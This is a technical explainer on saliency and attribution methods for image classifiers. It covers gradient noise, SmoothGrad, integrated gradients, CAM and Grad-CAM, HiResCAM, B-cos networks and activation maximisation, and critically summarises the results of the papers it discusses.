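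The scores may also overstate the improvement. In a variant of the test that filled missing pixels with random noise, filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score on ResNet-50 from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09 (lower is better). A smooth map inserts pixels in connected patches, which a classifier probably recognises more easily than scattered dots. Muzellec and colleagues checked whether smooth maps have a general advantage by scoring randomly placed blobs, which did badly. This doesn't rule out an advantage for smooth maps that are already roughly in the right place.

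To test whether the high frequencies carry information about the network, they also changed images slightly and used the gradient to predict the new score. The predictions were nearly as good after filtering out the high frequencies, so fine detail mattered little for the changes they tried. The unfiltered gradient would predict better for a change with the same fine pattern as the noise, because the network really is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours.

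### Depth

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied untrained ReLU networks that take a single number as input, so they could plot the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative was similar at neighbouring inputs, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. They call such gradients "shattered".

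The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active. Two inputs have similar derivatives if they share many active paths. Suppose that each input independently activates half of the units in every layer, so that a quarter are active for both. At each layer, a path that is active for one input then has a one in two chance of staying active for the other. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two derivatives is $1/2^L$.

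A skip connection adds a route that passes through no ReLU. In each block, this route adds 1 to the variance of the derivative and 1 to its covariance between the two inputs, while the route through the block's layers adds 1 and ½. The correlation is therefore multiplied by 1.5/2, or ¾, at each block. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance across a batch of images, makes the correlation decay much more slowly still. The signal on the skip route grows from block to block while the normalised output of each block's layers stays the same size, so later blocks change the signal proportionally less.

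| Network | Formula | $L = 10$ | $L = 50$ | $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | 0.001 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| Skip connections | $(3/4)^L$ | 0.056 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation | about $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

These figures apply to fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The coin-toss assumption describes two unrelated images. Two almost identical images activate almost the same units, so their gradients will be more alike than the figures in the table. In plain networks without batch normalisation, the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth. The original VGG networks don't use batch normalisation, so their gradients probably shatter less than the formula predicts.

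A test with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images supported the main result. Gradients for different images lost their common structure in a plain network of 50 layers and kept it in a residual one. But the residual network multiplied each block's correction by 0.1, which ordinary ResNets don't do. According to the theory, that factor raises the correlation at 100 layers from 0.1 to 0.7, so the test probably overstates how well ordinary ResNets preserve the common structure.

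Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients between images rather than between pixels, so the shattering they described is not quite the same as speckle within a map. Muzellec and colleagues compared frequencies within a map and found that high-frequency content stayed level inside each block of ResNet-50 and rose where the maps changed size. Stride and pooling therefore probably explain more of the speckle than depth does, while depth helps explain why a small change to a photograph can change its map.

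### Averaging over noisy copies

If the gradient changes erratically around an image, averaging it over nearby images should make it steadier. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the resulting maps:

$$\mathrm{SG}_c(x) = \frac{M_c(x + \epsilon_1) + M_c(x + \epsilon_2) + \dots + M_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}$$

Here $M_c(x)$ is the map for class $c$. Each $\epsilon$ contains one random number for every colour value, drawn afresh from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Ayyar and colleagues report that the method's inventors got the sharpest maps with $\sigma$ at 10% to 20% of the difference between the image's highest and lowest pixel values.

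SmoothGrad relies on the unwanted part of the gradient differing between noisy copies of the image, so that averaging cancels it. This is a reasonable assumption for shattering, and also for max-pooling, because the added noise changes which position in a region is largest. It fails for stride, because a strided filter covers the same pixels in every copy. Herdt and colleagues averaged their maps over 20 noisy copies, but the maps still had a checkerboard pattern until the strides were removed. This may also be why filtering improved SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 more than it improved the plain gradient.

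Averaging also changes what the map describes. With many copies, the average gradient is the gradient of a blurred score, which replaces each image's score with the mean score of its noisy neighbours. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the result slightly less precise as a local explanation than the plain gradient. Adding more noise makes the map smoother, but it also makes the blurred score less like the network's own score.

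Some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies aren't valid images. Adding noise to a pure white pixel makes it brighter than white half the time, and the network's behaviour there is of no interest. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, and puts their proportion at up to 12.62%. Keeping the copies within the valid range avoids this, but makes the noise on very bright and very dark pixels lopsided.

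*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists saturation as another problem SmoothGrad was meant to solve. SmoothGrad can solve it only if the noise moves the input to a region where the output still changes. For the saturated unit from an earlier section, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ would have to lower $x$ by five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. The averaged gradient is therefore almost always zero, like the original gradient.

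### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient at points between a baseline and the photograph. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps, and according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of it. They can check the sum using completeness, the property that the contributions add up to the change in output. Completeness formally requires a differentiable network, but ReLU's corner at zero is harmless. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the contributions for networks with ReLU and max functions agree with those for smooth approximations of the same networks.

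Integrated gradients assumes that the baseline represents the absence of information and that the images between the baseline and the photograph are informative about the photograph. With a black baseline, these images are darker copies of the photograph, and any black pixel gets a contribution of zero even if the network relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues say they have not addressed interactions between inputs. Their original claim that only integrated gradients satisfies their axioms was too strong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite counterexamples and offer four other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

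Integrated gradients do little to reduce noise, and were not designed to. On ResNet-50, Muzellec and colleagues measured how far each method's map moved when they added slight noise to the image. The distance was 0.67 for the plain gradient, 0.72 for integrated gradients and 0.22 for SmoothGrad. Sundararajan and colleagues claim only that their axioms rule out artefacts of the explanation method, not those of the data or the network. A checkerboard caused by a strided layer is an artefact of the network, so their claim does not cover it.

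One of those axioms, implementation invariance, requires the same contributions for any two networks that give equal outputs on every input. This guarantees little in practice, because it doesn't cover networks whose outputs are only nearly equal. Herdt and colleagues' altered ResNets gave nearly the same outputs as the originals, but their gradients were much smoother.

### When a change to the network gives a clearer map

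Changing how the network is trained can also make the maps clearer. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images sharpened the maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps, judged by eye.

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, preprint, November 2026) adds a fixed rule to each layer, modelled on Conway's Game of Life. The rule, which the paper calls lateral inhibition, strengthens or weakens a unit's output depending on the average activity of the eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input. It was tested mainly on small networks that classify handwritten characters. In a convolutional network with the rule, the average gradient was 4 to 14 times larger on the character than on the background. In the ordinary network, this ratio was much lower, and on one dataset the average gradient was larger on the background.

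Cohen and Gilmore warn that these maps show sensitivity, which need not mean that the network relies on the marked pixels. Part of the gradient runs through the fixed rule, which is most sensitive near the strokes of a character whatever the network has learned. They therefore ran a test without gradients on MNIST, replacing either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with random noise, and measured the accuracy:

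| Network | Noise on the digit | Noise on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with the rule | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, without the rule | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Fully connected, with the rule | 85.3% | 79.8% |

The convolutional network with the rule relied on the digit, as its maps suggested. The fully connected network's maps also favoured the digit, yet noise on the background hurt it more. When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the part of the gradient running through the rule, almost nothing was left, so the convolutional network's clear maps came from the rule. The rule had only a weak effect on the maps of a larger residual network, so its benefit may not carry over to the architectures researchers usually want to explain.

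## Which methods need a network built for them?

ConwayNet's clear maps came from a rule built into the network. Several better-known methods also depend on particular layers, which let them divide a class score exactly among positions in the image. Class activation mapping (CAM) needs a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. B-cos networks replace every linear operation. Grad-CAM runs on almost any convolutional network, but its map divides the score exactly for only some of them.

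### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, start from the way such a network computes a class score. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of channel $k$ at one position in the last feature maps, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Average pooling and the linear layer are both weighted sums, so we can swap their order:

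$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map. It has one value for each position, and the average of those values is the class score. Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's bias to zero because it had little or no effect on how well the network classified. Computing the map doesn't require a backward pass, and they enlarge it to the size of the photograph for display.

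AlexNet and VGG end in fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild them. They removed those layers, added a convolution with 1024 filters, global average pooling and one linear layer, and trained the result further on ImageNet. GoogLeNet already has the right ending, but they cut off its last few convolutional layers to get a finer map. The table gives the share of validation photographs for which each network's top guess was wrong:

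| Network | Original | Rebuilt for CAM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| AlexNet, with two more convolutional layers | n/a | 44.9% |

Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy usually drops by 1–2%. That is about right for top-5 accuracy, where the error rose by 0.8 percentage points for VGG and 1.9 for GoogLeNet, but it understates the drop in top-1 accuracy.

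The maps located objects better than gradients did. On the validation photographs for ImageNet's localisation task, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had an error of 43.0%, against 50.6% for gradient saliency on the original GoogLeNet. The boxes came from a simple threshold on the map, without a segmentation algorithm such as GraphCut, which may have compensated for poor maps in Simonyan and colleagues' work.

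The type of pooling also affected the boxes. When global max-pooling replaced average pooling, the rebuilt GoogLeNet classified almost as well (35.6% error), but its localisation error rose to 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that a maximum depends only on the strongest position, so training does not encourage the network to respond to the rest of the object. An average, however, rises with every part the network detects.

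### Replacing the weights with gradients

A rebuilt network is a different network, so its map doesn't explain the original one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoid rebuilding by using gradients in place of the linear layer's weights. They take the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every unit $A_{ij}^k$ in the last convolutional layer and average it over each feature map. The averages then serve as weights for the maps:

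$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes positions with negative values, which often lie on objects of other classes. Without it, the localisation error for VGG-16's top guess rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM. In the formula for $S_c$ above, each unit of channel $k$ appears once, multiplied by $w_k^c/Z$. The derivative is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, and averaging equal numbers leaves them unchanged:

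$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M_c)$$

The factor $1/Z$ disappears when software rescales the map for display. On GoogLeNet and ResNet, Grad-CAM is therefore CAM without the negative values.

VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the equivalence doesn't hold there, but Grad-CAM on the original network localised objects about as well as CAM on the rebuilt one. Its top-1 localisation error was slightly lower (56.5% against 57.2%) and its top-5 error slightly higher (46.4% against 45.1%).

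Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test described earlier, and its maps also differ between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and both animals a probability of practically zero. The maps for the two animals still marked the right places, which the researchers count as robustness. But the display stretches each map to the same range, so a reader can't tell from a map whether the network favours that class or has almost ruled it out.

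In a more practical example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses. It was 82% accurate on new photographs, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was relying on gender. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. This supports their reading of the maps, although counting the men and women in the training set would have suggested the same remedy.

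### What averaging the gradient loses

In a network that ends in a fully connected layer, each position has its own weight, and Grad-CAM averages these weights away. Suppose the last layer has one feature map with two positions, whose values are 3 and 1, and the class score weights them by 2 and −1:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 3 | 1 | |
| Weight in the class score | 2 | −1 | |
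| Contribution to the score | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM (average weight 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Grad-CAM gives the second position a positive value, even though that position lowered the score. The negative sign is lost before the final ReLU, so the ReLU can't remove the value.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging and multiply position by position:

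$$L^c_{\mathrm{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each derivative by the value at the same position, which gives 6 and −1 in the example. If exactly one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, these products add up to the class score minus its bias.

HiResCAM's guarantee does not hold in networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, because the derivative there is only a local approximation. In networks with global average pooling, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. HiResCAM is both exact and different from Grad-CAM only in networks with a single fully connected layer and no average pooling, which is unusual among the standard architectures. Draelos and Carin built such versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, for their experiments.

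Draelos and Carin report that Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 object classes, while HiResCAM's always matched them. The match was guaranteed, because they defined the true contributions with HiResCAM's own formula. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (for the ResNet, 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1%), and people who compared the maps tended to find Grad-CAM's bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap is therefore a poor test of an explanation. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, an accurate map should mark the tracks, even though they lie outside the train's outline.

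The difference could matter in medicine. With the same network and chest scans, HiResCAM marked the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall.

### The grid behind the map

All three methods produce one value for each position in the last feature maps, so the size of those maps sets the resolution. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Network | Last feature maps | Values in the map | Width of one cell |
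|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 pixels |
| ResNet-50, GoogLeNet | 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 pixels |

VGG's grid is finer because its fifth max-pooling layer comes after the last convolution, whereas ResNet shrinks its maps for the fifth time before its last group of blocks. Enlarging the map to cover the photograph makes it look smooth but adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues found that even maps made with VGG's grid could miss thin objects such as bicycles.

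Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, which enlarged its maps from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, and added a convolution. The localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although classification got worse. Because of the added convolution, the higher resolution may not explain the whole improvement.

An earlier layer of an unchanged network also gives a map with a finer grid, but this works less well. In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM located the cat and the dog throughout the last group of blocks but failed in earlier groups, where the maps are larger. Earlier layers respond to simpler patterns that many classes share. The derivative in these layers also varies from position to position, so averaging it loses information even in a network with global average pooling.

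CAM and HiResCAM can calculate exactly how much one cell of the last layer's grid contributed, but that cell's receptive field is much larger than the square it covers on the enlarged map. Evidence from outside that square can therefore appear inside it.

### B-cos networks

An exact division among the pixels themselves requires changes to the whole network. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the weighted sum in every unit. An ordinary unit computes $w^T x$, which equals the length of $w$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit rescales the weights to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

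$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^T x \; |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B = 2$, the unit responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For example, the input $(3, 4)$ has length 5. The weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ point in the same direction, so a unit with those weights outputs 5, the most that any B-cos unit can output for this input. The weights $(1, 0)$ have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so a unit with those weights outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

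For this particular input, the second unit behaves like a linear unit with weights $(0.6, 0)$. Every layer likewise behaves like a matrix whose entries depend on the image, and multiplying the matrices gives a single one:

$$f(x) = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1\, x = W(x)\,x$$

A pixel's contribution to a class score is its value times its entry in that class's row of $W(x)$. The network's only bias is a fixed constant at the output, so the contributions add up to the class score before that constant is added.

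A ReLU network without biases is also a single matrix for each image, so its maps also sum exactly to the class score, but they are as noisy as the gradients in the previous section. In a B-cos network, a high class score requires weights that point in the same direction as their inputs, so training pushes the weights towards patterns in the photographs. A row of $W(x)$ then looks like the object and can be shown as a colour picture. The network receives each colour value together with its complement, such as $r$ and $1 - r$, because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and could never contribute.

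A score can be divided exactly in more than one way. In the example with weights $(1, 0)$, the contributions are 1.8 and 0, but raising the second input from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 1.8 to about 1.54, because the input vector becomes less aligned with the weights. The ordinary gradient includes this effect, and multiplying it by the input gives contributions of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. *SIC* (2025), a paper on classifying images by similarity, argues that B-cos explanations satisfy Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms, including one that requires a nonzero contribution from any input that can change the output by itself. The argument treats $W(x)$ as fixed, but $W(x)$ changes with the input. B-cos maps therefore show contributions under one particular rule, and they don't replace the gradient as a measure of sensitivity.

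### What the design costs

For their ImageNet networks, Böhle and colleagues removed every ReLU, max-pooling layer and batch normalisation layer. Each unit instead takes the larger of two B-cos outputs. Accuracy fell in three of the four architectures:

| Architecture | Conventional accuracy | B-cos accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
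| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Training the B-cos DenseNet for twice as long, with a better schedule, closed its performance gap with the conventional version. The conventional networks came pretrained from a public library, so the differences also reflect how the networks were trained. The difference in running time is clearer, since the B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and use than conventional networks of the same size.

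To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a 3 by 3 grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the photograph of that class. B-cos maps scored close to the maximum and beat every other method they tried, including Grad-CAM, on both B-cos and conventional networks. A map that ignores the class would score badly, so the test detects the main fault of guided backpropagation. It doesn't measure whether the map marks the right parts within a photograph. They also used only photographs that the networks had classified correctly and with high confidence.

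In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) brought back normalisation in a form that adds no biases, and extended the B-cos design to ConvNeXt and ViT. Their best networks exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

### Converting a trained network

These networks still had to be trained from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead converts networks that are already trained. It starts with changes that leave the outputs the same, such as splitting each first-layer colour weight $w$ into $w/2$ for the colour and $-w/2$ for its complement. After the usual normalisation, the complement is the colour's negative, so the two halves add up to the original result. The method keeps the ReLUs, because a ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and both fit the single-matrix description.

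At this stage the network can produce colour maps, but they are hard to interpret. Arya and colleagues then raise $B$ from 1 to 2, remove the biases, and train the network further to recover its accuracy. For DenseNet-121, this was 4.7 times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy, and for a small ViT it was 9 times faster. These figures leave out the original training, which others had already done. They also converted CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and report that it remained competitive at recognising classes it had not been trained on.

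Converting a network changes its weights and outputs, so the new maps explain the converted network. Finding out why the original made a particular mistake still requires a method that works on the original, such as Grad-CAM.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends B-cos to other kinds of data. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts language models such as BERT and scores explanations partly by how far the prediction weakens when the words they mark as important are removed. B-cos explanations beat the strongest alternative on the conventional models by 14.63 points on average. That comparison is between explanations of different models, but B-cos explanations also beat other methods applied to the same converted model. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies the design to networks that process graphs.

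*FaCT* (2025) notes that a B-cos map shows where the important pixels are but not which concept the network found there. It adds sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a few active features at a time. Because the surrounding B-cos layers still act as matrices, the method can trace contributions from the pixels to each feature and from the features to the class score.

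Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, reject gradients, arguing that they don't directly measure the effect of changing a region. They divide the image into 64 regions and search for the combination that best preserves the prediction when the rest is hidden. This method needs no special layers, and on a ResNet-101 it achieved the best results so far on insertion and deletion tests. But the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't use masked images. The ResNet-101 baselines include the plain gradient but neither Grad-CAM nor a B-cos network, so the results don't show how much worse either would score.

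## How does activation maximisation find the input a unit prefers?

Activation maximisation needs no photograph, unlike the maps in the earlier sections, which explain a network's response to a particular one. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) because researchers could display first-layer filters as small pictures but had no general way to visualise later layers.

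A simpler approach is to collect the training images that activate a unit most strongly. The researcher then has to decide how many to keep, and guess what they have in common and which parts of each image matter. Erhan and colleagues saw no need to restrict the search to existing images.

### Why the search needs a limit

Let $h_{ij}(\theta, x)$ be the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$ for input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and biases, which stay fixed. Erhan and colleagues look for

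$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

The researcher fixes the norm $\lVert x \rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, at $\rho$. Without this limit, the response may have no maximum. For example, if a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and responds positively to an image, doubling every pixel value doubles the response.

"Activation" here means the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, before any non-linear function. Erhan and colleagues' networks used the sigmoid, whose gradient is close to zero for large positive and negative inputs. A ReLU's gradient is exactly zero when this sum is negative. Maximising the sum avoids both problems at the chosen unit, though not at units in earlier layers.

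The simplest case is a unit with two input pixels and weights (3, 4). Its response is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, which equals the length of the weights (5) times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. If the input has length 1, the response is highest when the angle is zero, so the preferred input is the filter rescaled to length 1, (0.6, 0.8), which gives a response of 5.

Gradient ascent finds the same answer. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so each step adds a multiple of (3, 4) to the input and then rescales the result to length 1. Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1:

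| Steps | Input | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| 5 | (0.70, 0.72) | 4.96 |
| Limit | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

Another way to limit the input is to subtract a penalty, as Simonyan and colleagues later did. The search then maximises $w^T x - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$. At the maximum the derivative is zero:

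$$w - 2\lambda x = 0, \qquad x^* = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 2.5$ this is again (0.6, 0.8), and with $\lambda = 5$ it is (0.3, 0.4). The pattern is the same, but its contrast now depends on both $\lambda$ and the unit's weights. Weights of (6, 8) would give (1.2, 1.6) with $\lambda = 2.5$, while a fixed norm of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) for both units.

In a deep network, fixing the image's norm and penalising a large norm can produce different patterns, because the best pattern at low contrast may not be the best at high contrast. Biases are one reason the best pattern can change with contrast. In a network made only of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, with no biases, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation, so the best pattern is the same at any contrast.

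### The first experiments

Erhan and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of non-convolutional network, deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders. A deep belief net is a stack of probabilistic models called restricted Boltzmann machines, each of which learns to model the outputs of the one below. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to reconstruct its input from a corrupted copy. Both networks had three hidden layers and learned without labels.

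Erhan and colleagues used two datasets, one of 2.5 million distorted versions of MNIST digits at 28 by 28 pixels and one of 100,000 patches of natural photographs at 12 by 12 pixels. For each unit in the second and third layers, they started from nine images of random pixels and changed each image in steps to raise the unit's activation. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples. They stopped when the activation was barely rising, and kept whichever of the nine results activated the unit most.

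Most starting inputs led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised the researchers, because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of its input and could easily have many separate peaks. They concluded that they had either been consistently lucky or found units with only one main peak.

They also fed each synthesised pattern to the other units. A pattern usually excited its own unit much more than the rest, so the method was not just finding images that excite every unit. In networks trained on digits, the patterns for third-layer units sometimes resembled digits, while in those trained on natural image patches, they included corners.

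On natural image patches, the deep belief net's first-layer filters looked worse than the autoencoder's clean edge detectors, but activation maximisation showed that the net's second-layer units preferred edges and gratings. Someone who looked only at the first layer might have wrongly dismissed the network as a bad model of images.

On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, different starting points no longer led to the same image. Erhan and colleagues suggested that larger patches vary too much for one image to represent a unit in a high layer. They did not test convolutional networks, but expected them to give good visualisations even for large images.

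### Two alternatives and the networks they need

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with two other methods. One generates images from a deep belief net while keeping a chosen unit switched on, or "clamped". The top two layers repeatedly sample each other's values, and the result passes down through the lower layers to the pixels. The average of many samples summarises the unit.

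The other method adds up the filters of the previous layer, each multiplied by its connection to the chosen unit. Erhan and colleagues kept the 100 strongest connections, a number they chose by eye. The method is quick, but it ignores the non-linear step between the layers. For a second-layer unit with weights $v$ above a sigmoid layer with weights $W$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = v^T \,\mathrm{diag}\big(s(1-s)\big)\, W$$

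where $s$ is the list of first-layer outputs. If none of these outputs is close to 0 or 1, the factors $s(1-s)$ are all similar, and the gradient points in roughly the same direction as $v^T W$, the sum of the filters.

With ReLUs, the sum of the filters can completely fail to show the input a unit prefers. Suppose a unit adds the outputs of two ReLUs whose filters are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The filters add up to (0, 0), a blank picture. But the unit computes the absolute value of $x_1$, so activation maximisation with an input norm of 1 finds (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on the starting point.

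| Method | What it requires | Deep belief net | Denoising autoencoder | Convolutional classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | A gradient from the unit to the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling with a clamped unit | A network that can generate inputs | Yes, before training with labels | No | No |
| Adding up filters | Weights between layers | Yes, approximately | Yes, approximately | Poorly, because of ReLUs and pooling |

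On the digits, the averaged samples looked like whole digits or two digits superimposed. Activation maximisation gave sharper patterns that looked more like parts of digits, and adding up filters recovered only some of those parts. Erhan and colleagues had no objective measure for comparing the methods, but they pointed out that a sampled digit also reflects all the other active units, so a part may describe the chosen unit more accurately.

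Activation maximisation became the standard method of the three largely because it requires little. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same formula, without the fixed norm, and requires only that the network's gradient can be computed.

### From an unlabelled face detector to ImageNet classes

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) applied the method to much larger images. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder on unlabelled 200 by 200 pixel frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Its best unit for detecting faces classified 81.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The image that maximised this unit's activation, with the image's norm fixed at 1, looked like a face.

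This network was also not convolutional, because units at different positions had different weights, although each unit took input from only a small region of the layer below. Local connections may therefore be enough to make large images manageable, even without shared weights. Le and colleagues show only one optimised image for the face unit, which does not show whether different starting points lead to similar images, and they warn that the search can stop at a local optimum.

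They also needed a collection of labelled faces to find the unit. In a classifier, the labels already identify the output unit for each class. Simonyan and colleagues used this in 2013 in what they believed was the first application of activation maximisation to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Their network had five convolutional and two fully connected layers and resembled a narrower AlexNet. For each class $c$ they looked for

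$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

With a step size of $\epsilon$, each step of gradient ascent changes the image as follows:

$$I \leftarrow I + \epsilon\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I\right)$$

The first term adds whatever raises the class score, and the second, which comes from the penalty, moves every pixel value slightly towards zero. Simonyan and colleagues started the search from an image of zeros. They had subtracted the average training image from every photograph before training, so zero represented that average, and they added it back to display the result. The penalty therefore discourages images far from the average photograph, but it does not favour natural shapes over unnatural ones, so later work added stronger image priors.

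The class images were recognisable, so Erhan and colleagues' expectation about convolutional networks was partly right. But starting from the same image always gives the same result, so this experiment could not show whether a class score has one main peak or many. The mixture of different views of an object in a single class image suggests that one image was not enough to represent a class.

### Class score or probability?

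As mentioned earlier, Simonyan and colleagues chose class scores because the probability $P_c$ can rise when other scores fall. A network with only two classes shows how large this effect can be:

| Change to the image | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| More evidence for a dog | 5 | 2 | 95.3% |
| Less evidence for a cat | 2 | −1 | 95.3% |

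The last image is no more dog-like than the original, according to the dog score. With many classes, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I}\right)$$

The sum is the average of the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by the class probabilities, so each step pushes down the scores of the classes to which the network currently assigns high probability.

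*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on GoogLeNet, also reports better pictures from class scores but offers another possible reason, that the softmax makes the search harder. The factor $P_c$ in the formula supports this idea, because it is only 0.001 when 1000 classes start out equally likely, which makes the gradient very small. However, the article reports that a mathematically equivalent objective, which is usually easier to optimise, seemed no better than the plain probability. That counts somewhat against the explanation, although it is only an impression from practice.

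Using the class score has a drawback of its own. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Suppose $g$ is ten times the brightness of the top-left pixel. The classifier makes the same predictions as before, but maximising any class score now brightens that pixel, whereas maximising a probability does not.

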